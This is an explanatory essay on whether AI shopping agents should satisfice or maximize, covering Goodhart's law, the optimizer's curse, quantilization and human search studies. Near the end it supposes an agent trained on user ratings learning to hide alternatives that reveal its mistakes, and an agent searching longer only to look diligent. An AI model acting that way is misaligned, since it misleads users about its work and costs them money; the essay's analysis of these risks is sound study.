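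These results follow from assumptions about a rational searcher. Ma also tested the approach on search logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Rankings learned from how far people looked agreed with expert judgments better than rankings learned from their clicks. This is evidence that people's stopping points carry information about quality, but that could be true even if people don't follow the rule exactly. The model also assumes that the site ranks items by its honest estimate of their relevance and leaves out sponsored results. An agent that trusts the top position just as much on a page full of advertisements would stop too soon.

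### A threshold that nothing can meet

An agent can also aim too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a satisficer that chooses again and again among the same options, rather like a household that orders groceries every week and doesn't know which shop is most reliable. There were eight options, each with its own fixed chance of success. The satisficer scored each option as

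I = (share of past tries) × (average result − S)

and picked the highest score, where S is its threshold. If some option has an average above S, its score is positive and grows as the satisficer keeps using it, so the satisficer sticks with it. If every average is below S, all the scores are negative. The least-tried options then tend to have scores closest to zero, and the satisficer keeps moving to them.

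With S at 100% success, the satisficer never stopped trying bad options, even after it had plenty of evidence about them. Shinriki and colleagues measured its regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Averaged over 1,000 runs, regret grew at a constant rate because the satisficer kept trying those options.

Lowering the threshold in response to evidence reduced the regret. In the tested version, the threshold could not exceed a cap, which moves towards the best average found so far as evidence accumulates that the other options are worse. With two options averaging 80% and 50%, the cap is still above 100% after three tries of the weaker one, so the threshold doesn't change. After ten tries, the cap is about 84%, so a higher threshold would fall to that level. This rule makes Simon's vague principle precise, although the simulations don't show that it is the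 best way to do so.

Maximizing is also a special case of the model. If the threshold S lies between the true values of the best and second-best options, only the best one qualifies, and a satisficer that finds it has maximized. But the designer would need to know the values of the two best options to set S there on purpose, and the search is supposed to discover those values.

The grocery comparison has limits, since someone buying one flight doesn't get hundreds of tries. If no flight meets the threshold, the agent reads the whole list and buys nothing. Suppose the traveller required a nonstop daytime flight for at most $250. None of the four flights qualifies, so the agent has to relax a requirement. It could raise the price limit by $18 and buy C, or allow one stop and buy B for $246. Simon let aspirations fall on one or more attributes until some option qualified, but he didn't specify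 which to relax first. If the agent knew that the traveller would pay up to $40 to avoid a stop, it would choose C.

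## The case for choosing the best option within learned limits

An agent can use the traveller's limits to reject flights and then look for the best of the rest. Defenders of this middle position accept that a program has little reason to stop searching early, since it doesn't get tired, and that buyers have minimums they won't give up for a discount. Their main argument for the limits would hold even if searching took no time or effort. Every objective leaves something out, and the more options an agent examines, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because it is terrible in some way the objective doesn't measure.

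### Screen, then choose

The agent works in two steps:

1. Keep the options that meet every hard constraint and every tolerance the agent has inferred. Call this set F.
2. Choose the option in F with the smallest f(x), where f includes the stated objective and whatever the user would trade against it.

On the Lisbon list, only B and C pass the first step. The second step, where f(x) is the price plus $40 per stop, selects C regardless of the list's order.

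If f were the price alone, the agent would buy B. So the agent has to learn both what the traveller would refuse and what she would pay extra for, perhaps from her past bookings or her answers to questions.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same rule to language models' replies. Its method, SITAlign, makes a reply as helpful as possible while keeping other qualities, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. To show that a threshold could be enough, the researchers had GPT-4 judge replies grouped by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies scoring above −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further would have achieved little. In one test, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold and still beat a method that adds up weighted scores, by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness.

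### What a low price can buy

Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, explain some other rules that use limits or rankings with the example of a tourist choosing a restaurant. A lexicographic chooser picks the option that is best on the attribute she cares about most, so if that is price, she flies on A. A chooser who eliminates by aspects applies one cut-off after another until a single option remains. The traveller's own limits leave both B and C, so this chooser has to add a cut-off that the traveller doesn't actually have. Insisting on a nonstop flight leaves C, while lowering the price limit to $250 leaves B. Under the two-step rule, the agent applies only the traveller's real limits, then uses her $40 trade-off to choose between B and C.

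A single weighted score, like the one in Montgomery and colleagues' shopbot, also picks C and needs no limits. But if the score adds $40 per stop, A would win if its fare dropped below $188. Also adding $10 for every hour beyond seven would lower that threshold to $68. As long as each defect adds a fixed amount to the score, a big enough discount can make up for all of them, whereas under the two-step rule A fails the first step at any fare.

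Some evidence suggests that people choose with limits of this kind. *A Satisficing Choice Model* describes an experiment that recorded what people looked at and what they chose. A model in which an option had to meet limits on several attributes, with no trade-offs between them, predicted choices better than a standard model based on weighted scores. The results also supported a rule of stopping at a satisfactory option, so they support the middle position's use of limits more than its second step, choosing the best option within them.

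### Goodhart's law in a shopping list

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, among flights a traveller would seriously consider, a lower price usually means a better deal. But once an agent selects on price alone, the flights it picks include some that are cheap because something is wrong with them.

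Suppose one in 200 online offers for a camera is a fake, every fake is cheaper than every genuine offer, and the agent can't tell them apart. If it buys the cheapest of 10 offers, it gets a fake about 5% of the time. With 100 offers the figure is 39%, and with 1,000 it is 99%. The risk rises even though the agent judges cameras as well as before, because reading more offers makes it more likely to come across a fake, and it buys a fake whenever it sees one.

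Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways for a measure to fail, and a shopping agent can run into all of them:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains errors, and picking a high score also picks a lucky error. A hotel may top the ranking partly because the agent underestimated its fees.
- **Extremal:** the measure works in the usual range but not at the edge. A $200 fare may be a better deal than a $250 one, while a $40 fare is probably a mistake that the airline will cancel.
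- **Causal:** the agent changes the measure without improving what it stands for. It could lower the total by removing the traveller's checked bag from the order.
- **Adversarial:** somebody else manipulates the measure. A seller could cut the advertised price and add charges later.

Sellers have made it harder for people to compare products for years. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied retailers whose customers relied heavily on a price search engine. Easy comparison made demand for some products extremely sensitive to price. The retailers responded by making comparison harder, for example by attracting shoppers with a cheap, low-quality product and then trying to sell them a better one.

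Airlines now charge separately for bags and seats that the ticket used to include. *The Sky's the Limit* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, concluded that this hides the full cost of a trip and makes fares harder to compare. Brueckner's *Product Unbundling in the Travel Industry* found that airlines lower their fares when they introduce a bag fee, but on average by less than the fee. Passengers who check a bag therefore pay more in total, even though the lower fare moves their flight up in a list sorted by fare.

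Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine can eventually raise the included attributes only by lowering others. If it settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum.

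In one of their examples, a person values four attributes equally, and the squares of the attributes' levels can add up to at most 100. If all four are at 5, their total value is 20. A machine that counts only two of them would raise those to about 7.1 each and let the other two fall. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total drops to about 14.1. Under fairly general conditions, if an omitted attribute can get bad enough, the person ends up worse off than when she started, whichever attributes she put in the objective.

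A shopping agent has less power than this machine because it doesn't design flights. The most harm it can do is to buy the worst flight on sale. But a long list of flights offers many combinations of price and discomfort, so a thorough search for the lowest price can come close to the result in the model.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent that leaves nothing out has to estimate some things, such as how noisy a hotel is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased.

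Suppose all the hotels in a city are equally good for the traveller. The agent estimates each one's value in dollars, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20, and picks the hotel with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high by about $31 on average with 10 hotels, $50 with 100, and $65 with 1,000.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, but its true value is no higher. The chosen option must therefore be overestimated by at least as much as the truly best one, whose error averages zero.

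The gap is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With the same $20 errors, the average disappointment is $17 when the options are equal. It falls to about $11 when they are $20 apart, and the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. When they are $40 apart, it is about $4, and the agent picks the best one 92% of the time. Errors shared by every option also do less damage. If the agent underestimates the taxi fare from the airport by $15 for every flight, the ranking doesn't change.

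The curse alone is not a reason to search less. If 1,000 hotels are equally good, the traveller loses nothing by staying in the one with the highest estimate, although she may be annoyed that it isn't as good as promised. She can lose when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose one well-documented hotel is worth $100 to her beyond its price, and the agent knows this almost exactly. Other hotels, with few reviews, are each worth $90, and the agent's estimates for them have the same $20 errors. One such hotel looks better than the $100 hotel 31% of the time. With ten, at least one looks better about 97% of the time, so searching further makes the traveller more likely to lose $10.

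The harm from choosing by an imperfect measure depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, choosing a higher M keeps helping, although M becomes a weaker guide to G near the top. If ξ follows a power law, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible, a higher M can mean a lower G among the highest-scoring options.

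For such cases, they suggest not selecting a smaller share of the options than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between M and G. A correlation of 0.9 sounds excellent, but it gives an α of about 49%, so the agent should not be pickier than taking something from the top half. To choose safely from the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give some support to maximizing. They allow a measure's error to depend on the goal. They find that if both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure higher raises the goal without limit. In another case, where the error follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is low, pushing the measure higher drives the goal down to its minimum.

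Neither paper measured errors in shopping, but both patterns seem plausible there. Errors about the cost of breakfast or the comfort of a seat are common but small, and a maximizer can tolerate them. The case for limits is strongest for purchases that risk rare, expensive errors such as fraud, cancelled bookings and missed connections.

### What the remedies cost

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. The adjusted value is

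m + w(v − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where v is the estimate, m is the average value of similar options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent believes that hotels with few reviews are worth $90 on average, with a τ of $10 and a σ of $20. Then w is 0.2, and a hotel with an estimate of $121 gets an adjusted value of about $96. The agent books the well-documented hotel at $100.

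This requires the agent to know m, τ and σ, and Ben-Haim asks where such figures are supposed to come from. If the list of options is long, the agent can use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate the average, m, and the spread, τ, from the options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and another paper from around the same time both used this method. The agent still needs σ, which it could get by comparing earlier estimates with how the stays turned out.

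Shrinking also makes the agent pass over some excellent hotels because they are new and have few reviews. If every estimate is equally reliable and is shrunk toward the same average, the ranking doesn't change. Shrinking also doesn't correct for attributes that the estimate leaves out.

Ben-Haim's alternative, robust satisficing, doesn't need a full set of probabilities. The agent sets a minimum value and chooses the option that would still meet it after the largest overestimate, measured in multiples of that option's typical error. With a minimum of $80, the hotel with an estimated value of $121 has a margin of $41, or about two typical errors of $20. If the typical error for the well-documented hotel, valued at $100, is $5, its $20 margin is four typical errors, so the agent books that one. With a high enough minimum, the agent would book the riskier hotel instead.

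Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest not letting the machine change attributes outside its objective. A shopping agent could approximate this by rejecting anything unusual, such as a flight in the worst 5% on any attribute in the booking data. This would protect the traveller from a change of airport she hadn't thought to mention, provided the data recorded airport changes. But with 20 independent attributes, only about 36% of flights would pass every test. Rejecting only the worst 1% on each attribute would let through about 82% but give less protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes steady.

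Another remedy, quantilization, comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. The agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they meet its objective and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm from unforeseen problems is at most ten times what it would be under that distribution.

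In the camera market, an agent that picks any offer at random gets a fake 0.5% of the time. If it picks at random from the cheapest tenth, it gets a fake about 5% of the time, however many offers it reads. With 1,000 offers, an agent that always buys the cheapest gets a fake 99% of the time. If genuine prices are spread evenly between $200 and $400, a random pick from the cheapest tenth costs about $10 more on average than the cheapest genuine camera.

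This also gives a new reason to settle for a good enough offer. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. An agent that reads the offers in random order and stops at the first one in the cheapest tenth chooses exactly as the quantilizer does. It would be safer than a maximizer in this market even if searching took no time or effort. But real shopping sites don't list their offers in random order.

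The protection quantilization offers depends on the starting distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues for using human behaviour, because designers may forget to account for some failures in the objective but should at least account for mistakes that people often make. For flights, the agent could use what earlier travellers booked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the agent uses the list of offers itself, a dishonest seller can make it more likely to choose a fake by posting a hundred more of them.

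Choosing at random also wastes good information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that weaker optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. On the Lisbon list, picking at random from the better half by price and stops would give the traveller B half the time, although the agent has every reason to prefer C. Small risks add up. If each purchase carries a 5% risk of a fake, a person who makes 50 purchases in markets like the camera one has a 92% chance of getting at least one. Limits based on good information, such as refusing sellers with no trading history, can do better on both price and risk, but only if somebody has thought of the problem.

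### When a limit is wrong

If the agent has inferred the wrong limit, it can hide good options from the traveller. Suppose it sees that she has never paid more than $250 for a flight and treats that as her maximum. It removes C and buys B, leaving her $18 worse off by her own reckoning. She may be happy with B and not complain, in which case the agent won't learn that its limit was too strict. A limit that is too loose is easier to correct. If the agent had no limits on duration or landing time, A would reach the second step, but C would still beat it there. If A ever did win, the traveller would notice the problem when she landed at two in the morning.

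The agent should therefore set inferred limits loosely and leave finer distinctions to the second step. It can also tell her what it left out, such as a $212 flight with two stops that landed at 02:10. One line is enough to reveal a mistaken limit, but a long list of rejected flights would give her back the work she wanted to avoid.

Exact cut-offs also reject near misses. A fifth flight, E, might cost $190, have no stops, take seven hours and land at 5:50 a.m. It would miss the traveller's 6 a.m. limit by ten minutes, so the agent would reject it and buy C for $78 more, even though most people would want to hear about E.

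For each threshold, SITAlign calculates a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, that measures how much the objective would improve if the threshold were slightly relaxed. A shopping agent can do something similar by running its search again with one limit loosened at a time. Loosening the landing-time limit by ten minutes would allow E, which saves $78. Raising the price limit would gain nothing, because D scores worse than C. Loosening the duration limit alone would not allow A, which also lands at night, so the agent needs to mention only E.

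Limits can also change during a search. Sandorf and colleagues describe a car buyer who wants good fuel economy and a large engine. After visiting some dealers, she realises that a large engine usually means worse fuel economy, and she accepts a smaller one. An agent that treated her original wishes as fixed might reject the car she would have ended up buying.

Ranking flights only by price in the second step creates a further problem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute left out of the objective falls to its minimum, and a limit only raises that minimum. With thousands of flights to choose from, an agent may find that the cheapest one within the traveller's limits takes 11 hours and 55 minutes and lands at 06:05. She might accept either the long journey or the early arrival, but not both. The objective in the second step therefore has to reward flights for being comfortably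 within her limits.

One way to do this is to put a band around each limit, which also helps with near misses. The agent could ignore duration up to 10 hours, add $20 to the score for each hour between 10 and 14, and refuse anything longer. A 13-hour flight would then have to be $60 cheaper than an otherwise identical 10-hour one to score the same, and the agent would reject a 19-hour trip at any price. Some travellers would spend 19 hours getting to Lisbon for $20. For them, duration is a strong dislike that money can offset, so the agent should include it in the score rather than use it as a limit.

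## How people shop and what leaves them satisfied

An agent that chooses by thresholds will at least behave in a way people recognise, if they choose that way themselves. If the best purchase pleases people most, the agent should search hard for it. Economists and psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly on students. They found that people use thresholds loosely, and that the thresholds change with the effort of searching. They also found a weaker link between getting more and feeling satisfied than one might expect.

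### Prizes written as sums

A researcher watching someone shop usually can't tell whether the shopper missed the best option, because only the shopper knows what she likes. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by using amounts of money as the options, so the best option was the largest amount. Each amount was written out in words as a chain of additions and subtractions, which students at New York University had to work out. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, with three or seven operations in each option. The average prize was about $4 and the largest possible was $35. The students saw a graph of the prize distribution beforehand and received the amounts they had chosen in two of the rounds.

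In the simplest version, 22 students chose without a time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up $3.12 per round on average. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up $7.12.

A second version, with 76 students, recorded how they searched. Each student had two minutes and could change her selection whenever she liked. The computer then picked a random moment from those two minutes, and she won whatever she had selected then. This gave her good reason to keep her selection on the best sum she had found so far.

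A satisficer who works through the options one by one should switch only to larger amounts. The students nearly always did, and only about 10% of rounds included a switch to a smaller one. A satisficer should also stop once her amount passes some fixed level and continue if it hasn't. Caplin and colleagues estimated that level for each type of list:

| Options | Operations in each | Estimated threshold | Best option missed |
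|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% |

The thresholds correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with the simple sums and 78% with the complicated ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. Two other explanations fit less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount immediately would have kept going, but they stopped early. If students had read every sum, only enormous arithmetic mistakes could have explained their choices, and even simulated students who made such mistakes found the best option more often than the real ones did.

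Thresholds were lower for more complicated sums, as search theory predicts. A sum with seven operations takes more effort to work out than one with three, so a searcher should settle for less, just as she should when each flight quote costs more to get.

The theory did not predict that thresholds would rise with the length of the list, because the expected gain from working out one more sum depends on the amount already in hand and the distribution of prizes, not on how many sums are left. Students with 10 simple sums were willing to stop once they held $9.54, when they could expect to gain about 36 cents from one more sum. Students with 40 equally simple sums kept going until they held $15.54, when the expected gain had fallen to about 8 cents.

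Caplin and colleagues suggested that students may search too much in long lists. The students may also have brought a habit from ordinary shopping, where looking at more products teaches a buyer what is available. Ma's search-engine user has the same good reason to keep reading, but these students already knew the distribution.

Students' behavior in the second version also suggested that they were following a habit. As the two minutes passed, further search became less likely to affect the prize, so the best strategy was to accept smaller and smaller amounts. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this. They thought the students might be satisficing for Simon's original reason, which is that a simple rule works well enough in many situations.

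About half of the students worked mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best option when it was far down the list.

### A second look at the shelf

Choosing between snacks is closer to real shopping than choosing between amounts of money, which have only one attribute and can be ranked without thinking. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues had 41 hungry students rate each of a range of familiar snacks, then gave them three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 of them while a camera tracked their eyes.

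The chance that participants stopped searching rose gradually with the rating of the snack they saw and never passed 50%, even for favourites and even with time left. If they were strict satisficers, it would have jumped from about zero to 100% as soon as they saw a snack above their threshold. A hybrid rule fitted better. Under it, the chance of stopping grows with both the value of the best snack seen so far and the time spent, and people then usually pick the best snack they have seen.

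People may choose differently when they have only three seconds. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit and asked 49 people to choose from sets of 9 to 36 snacks. A strict satisficer stops at the first acceptable item, so if she hasn't looked at everything, she should take the last item she looked at. People took the last item only 44.6% of the time. They weren't maximizing over the whole display either, because they left some snacks unseen, but 84% of the time they picked the highest-rated snack they had seen.

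Thomas and colleagues found that a probabilistic form of satisficing, much like the hybrid rule, predicted what people chose and how long they took slightly better than the other models did. A model in which people compare snacks as their eyes move back and forth better explained why they tended to choose the ones they had looked at longest. These results suggest that people may tend to use thresholds but don't follow them strictly.

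*A Satisficing Choice Model*, an eye-tracking study by Stüttgen and colleagues, found stronger support for satisficing, but its shoppers kept looking after they had found something acceptable. Sandorf and colleagues report that Stüttgen's team thought these shoppers might be confirming a good choice. They also report that the shoppers stopped seeking new alternatives once they had a satisfactory one. These findings can both be true if the shoppers mostly looked again at products they had already seen. Such a shopper has settled on a purchase but wants reassurance, which an agent could provide by showing its choice beside one close alternative.

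Where a product sits can change what people buy. In the three-second experiment, the snack in the middle of a display of nine was almost 60% more likely to be chosen than similar snacks elsewhere. Reutskaja and colleagues also found that students chose better when their favourites happened to be where they usually looked. On a scale where 0% is an average snack and 100% is the best on the screen, choices scored 91% in the most favourable displays and 30% in the least. Thomas and colleagues found no such effect when people could take their time. A hurried purchase is therefore weaker evidence of what someone likes than an unhurried one.

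Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to thresholds. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a 2012 study by De los Santos and colleagues, who used the browsing records of 152,000 people to see where book buyers had looked in the week before a purchase. Buyers did not visit every shop, and in 37% of cases they did not buy from the cheapest one. Some may have been loyal to a shop, as Dealtime's users were to Amazon. But the researchers also found that a low price did not make buyers more likely to stop searching, and that buyers often went back to a shop they had already passed over. They concluded that these shoppers behaved more like Stigler's buyer, who decides in advance how many sellers to check, than like a buyer with a reservation price.

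### Too little search when it is free, too much when it costs

People also misjudge how much to search. In *Consumer Search*, Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001) asked 97 business students in Hong Kong to imagine choosing a flat to rent from a list of 20 or 60, which they visited one at a time. Each visit told them only how the flat ranked among those they had already seen. They could rent it, visit the next one, or call about an earlier flat, which became 10% less likely to be available with every visit since. They earned 10 Hong Kong dollars if they rented the best flat on the list and nothing otherwise. Each student played 100 rounds, and some also paid a fee for each visit.

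The best policy is to visit a certain number of flats, then try to rent the best one so far. If that flat is no longer available, the student should take the next one that is better than all the earlier ones. Students usually made their first attempt by calling about an earlier flat. The table shows when they made those calls on average, and what they earned over the 100 rounds.

| Flats on the list | Fee per visit | Best time to act | Average time of call | Average earnings | Earnings under the best policy |
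|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | visit 15 | visit 11.8 | $422 | $500 |
| 20 | $0.30 | visit 6 | visit 9.8 | $53 | $90 |
| 60 | none | visit 32 | visit 25.4 | $311 | $395 |
| 60 | $0.10 | visit 13 | visit 21.2 | −$20 | $53 |

The students responded to the fee, but not nearly enough. On the shorter list, the fee should have made them act nine visits earlier, but they acted only two visits earlier. On the longer list, the average student who paid fees would have done better by not playing.

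Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern, because a student who should act at visit 6 of 20 has more room to be late than early, while one who should act at visit 15 has more room to be early. But random mistakes don't explain why the students with 60 free visits stopped too soon, since they should have acted near the middle of the list.

Zwick and colleagues found that irrelevant information also influenced students. When they had visited many flats without finding a new favourite, they were more likely to take the next new favourite they found. Because the list is in random order, a long gap is not evidence about the remaining flats, but it seems to make people nervous about waiting.

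Other tasks give similar results. In a game from *When to stop?* (Bouhlel, Chessa and colleagues, 2019), each turn spent exploring left one turn fewer to collect the payoff from what the player found. Players explored too much when it meant giving up a lot and too little when it meant giving up relatively little. *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* reports the same two errors among healthy adults who could pay for more information before deciding.

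Practice can help people decide when to stop searching. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) had people search repeatedly through values drawn from the same distributions, so that they could learn what a good value looked like. They eventually stopped at nearly the right time, and models based on thresholds described their behavior best. A household that has bought coffee every week for years may therefore have a sensible threshold for its price, but it has little practice at buying a flight to Lisbon.

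An agent that copied people's stopping points would make the same errors. Its searches cost little, and people tend to stop too soon when searching costs little. Zwick's experiment probably overstates the loss in ordinary shopping, though, because a student who rented the second-best flat earned nothing. A real tenant would be nearly as happy in the second-best flat as in the best, and would lose much less by stopping early.

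### Better jobs, less satisfaction

The psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues argued in 2002 that trying to get the best can make people unhappy. They wrote a 13-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person tends to maximize. Some items asked about high standards, others about habits such as checking other radio stations during a good song, and others about how hard the person found it to choose. Across several samples totaling more than 1,700 people, those with high scores reported less happiness, optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and more depression, perfectionism and regret.

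In a 2006 follow-up study, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz surveyed 548 students from 11 universities as they looked for their first jobs after graduation. Students who scored high on the questionnaire found jobs that paid an average of about $44,500 a year, 20% more than the roughly $37,100 earned by those who scored low. Yet the high scorers were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted and felt worse during the search. The researchers linked this partly to the high scorers' attention to jobs they hadn't got and their greater reliance on outside sources, such as other people's advice and published rankings.

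The study shows that two groups of students differed, but the groups may have differed in other ways before anyone applied for a job. It therefore doesn't prove that people should settle, though it is often cited as proof. An anxious student might apply to more employers, earn more as a result, and be dissatisfied with almost any job. If so, telling her to stop earlier would cost her money without making her happier.

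Critics also doubted that the questionnaire measured maximizing well. In 2008, Dalia Diab and colleagues wrote a new one that focused on wanting the best. They found that scores on it were unrelated to dissatisfaction with life, and concluded that the link between maximizing and unhappiness might be a product of poor measurement. The same year, Nenkov and colleagues found that the original items measured three separate things: high standards, searching through alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. A person who finds every decision painful will score high on the third and may well be unhappy, whether or not she insists on the best. In 2016, Schwartz himself, with Nathan Cheek, proposed a narrower definition of maximizing as aiming to get the best and searching through alternatives to find it. They left out difficulty in deciding, which they treated as a possible result of maximizing.

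For a shopping agent, these distinctions matter more than the total score. A user can keep her high standards and leave the search to the agent. If her unhappiness comes from searching and deciding, she could get a better result without most of it. If it comes from caring about the options she missed, the agent won't help her much, and it could make things worse by telling her about more of them.

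### Twenty-four jams

Long lists of options also have a bad reputation. In 2000, Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at a grocery shop that sometimes displayed 24 jams and sometimes 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Psychologists call it choice overload when people facing more options put off the choice, fall back on a default, or like what they choose less.

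Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect of having more options was almost zero, but it varied widely between experiments, and in some of them having more options helped.

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman tried to explain the variation using 99 results from about 7,200 people. Overload was more likely when the options were complicated, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they liked, or they wanted to make a choice rather than just browse. These findings are consistent with the zero average, since having more options could help in some conditions and hurt in others.

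Search theory gives one reason why a longer list might put people off. If each option takes more effort to examine than the last, or if a buyer first has to learn what counts as good, a long list may not seem worth starting. Extra options can't hurt a buyer who already knows the range of quality and can examine each option with the same small effort, because she can ignore them.

This evidence is about how many options the shopper sees, so it doesn't give an agent a reason to search less. An agent can read 500 flights and show the traveller two. The conditions for choice overload fit flights rather well, because flights have many attributes and most people don't buy them often.

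### Satisfaction with an agent's search

In all these studies people searched for themselves. Koren and Sarne (2023), in *Satisfaction-Maximizing Optimal Stopping*, studied an agent that searched on a person's behalf, in settings where looking further can cost money and the agent has to decide when to stop. They compared three strategies:

- **Profit-maximizing:** the agent stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost.
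- **Crowdsourced:** the agent uses the highest-ranked of the strategies that Koren and Sarne gathered through crowdsourcing.
- **Behavioural:** the agent follows Koren and Sarne's own strategy, which relies on behavioural features and aims to satisfy the user.

Profit and satisfaction were only loosely correlated. On average, people were substantially more satisfied with the behavioural strategy than with either of the others, including the crowd's favourite. This suggests that asking people how an agent should search is not a reliable way to find the method they will like most.

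Sarne and Aumann (2024) place this result in a wider pattern in *Satisfaction-Maximizing Autonomous Agents*, a description of a research project. Earlier studies have commonly found that users' satisfaction with an agent doesn't directly reflect the quality of the final outcome. How the interaction unfolds has a large effect when the task involves a series of decisions or repeated contact with the user.

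In the earlier example with $2 quotes, an agent can make the right decision and still disappoint the traveller. The best policy there is to take the first quote below about $228. If the first quote is $230, the agent should refuse it, because continuing costs slightly less on average. But about 39% of the time, the traveller ends up paying more in total than if the agent had bought the $230 ticket. She may well blame the agent if she watched it turn that ticket down.

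An agent trying to spare her that annoyance could buy the $230 ticket, which would cost her less than $2 extra on average. That seems worth it. But the same agent might refuse a good first offer because she would think it hadn't tried, or keep searching after a run of poor results just to look diligent. Those habits could cost her more, and she couldn't easily notice them.

A loose correlation between profit and satisfaction doesn't mean that people want less profit. Satisfaction with a search also differs from satisfaction with a purchase. People who follow an agent's progress see every chance it misses, which they wouldn't see if they only received the ticket by email. In either case, a month later the money may matter more to them than how the agent found the ticket.

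### Which of a shopper's habits to copy

The thresholds at which students stopped in the sums experiment ranged from $6.36 to $15.54, depending on how hard the sums were and how many were on the screen, so they didn't reflect a stable preference. Every student presumably preferred more money to less, so an agent that could do the arithmetic should have given each of them the largest prize on the list.

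Some of a traveller's limits come from the effort of searching, and others from what she wants in a trip. She may stop at a $280 fare because she is tired of looking, and would take the same trip for $268 if the agent offered it at no extra effort. But she would still refuse flight A, which lands at two in the morning, even if the agent found it instantly and for free. The agent should respect the second kind of limit and ignore the first, but the two can look identical in her booking history. A choice model that estimates thresholds from past purchases can therefore confuse them unless it accounts for how hard it was to search.

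Even when the agent does all the searching, the traveller still has to read what it shows her, and she may worry about whether it chose well. If it returns 30 flights that meet her limits, she still has to choose among them, which people seem to find the hardest part.

Her regret also depends on which alternatives she sees. If the agent buys flight B for $246 and doesn't mention the others, she lands in the afternoon and is content. If it then tells her that flight C was nonstop and cost only $22 more, she is likely to be annoyed, even though her trip hasn't changed. If it buys C and mentions that flight A cost $212, she may briefly wonder about the extra $56, until she reads that A takes 19 hours. These comparisons can make her uneasy, but she needs them to correct a bad choice next time.

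A company could therefore raise its agent's ratings by hiding the alternatives. If it trains the agent on those ratings, the agent may learn to leave out the options that would reveal its mistakes.

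## What AI agents do when several options qualify

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents often stop searching before they find the best option, even though they can easily read more listings. When a user asks for the best option and the agent has to search for it, the agent usually returns one that meets her conditions but isn't the best available. When she states no objective and the agent can see all the options, the more capable models choose consistently, but according to their own preferences.

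### Asked for the best

The travel-planning test COMPASS measures how far agents fall short. Qin and colleagues first posted it in October 2025 and later updated it with newer models. Agents plan trips to 20 American national parks using 18 tools, including a hotel search, a flight search and a calculator, and a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. Of the 281 tasks, 142 need only a hotel and 69 need a flight as well. The other 70 also need a trail permit, and the dates when permits are available limit the rest of the trip.

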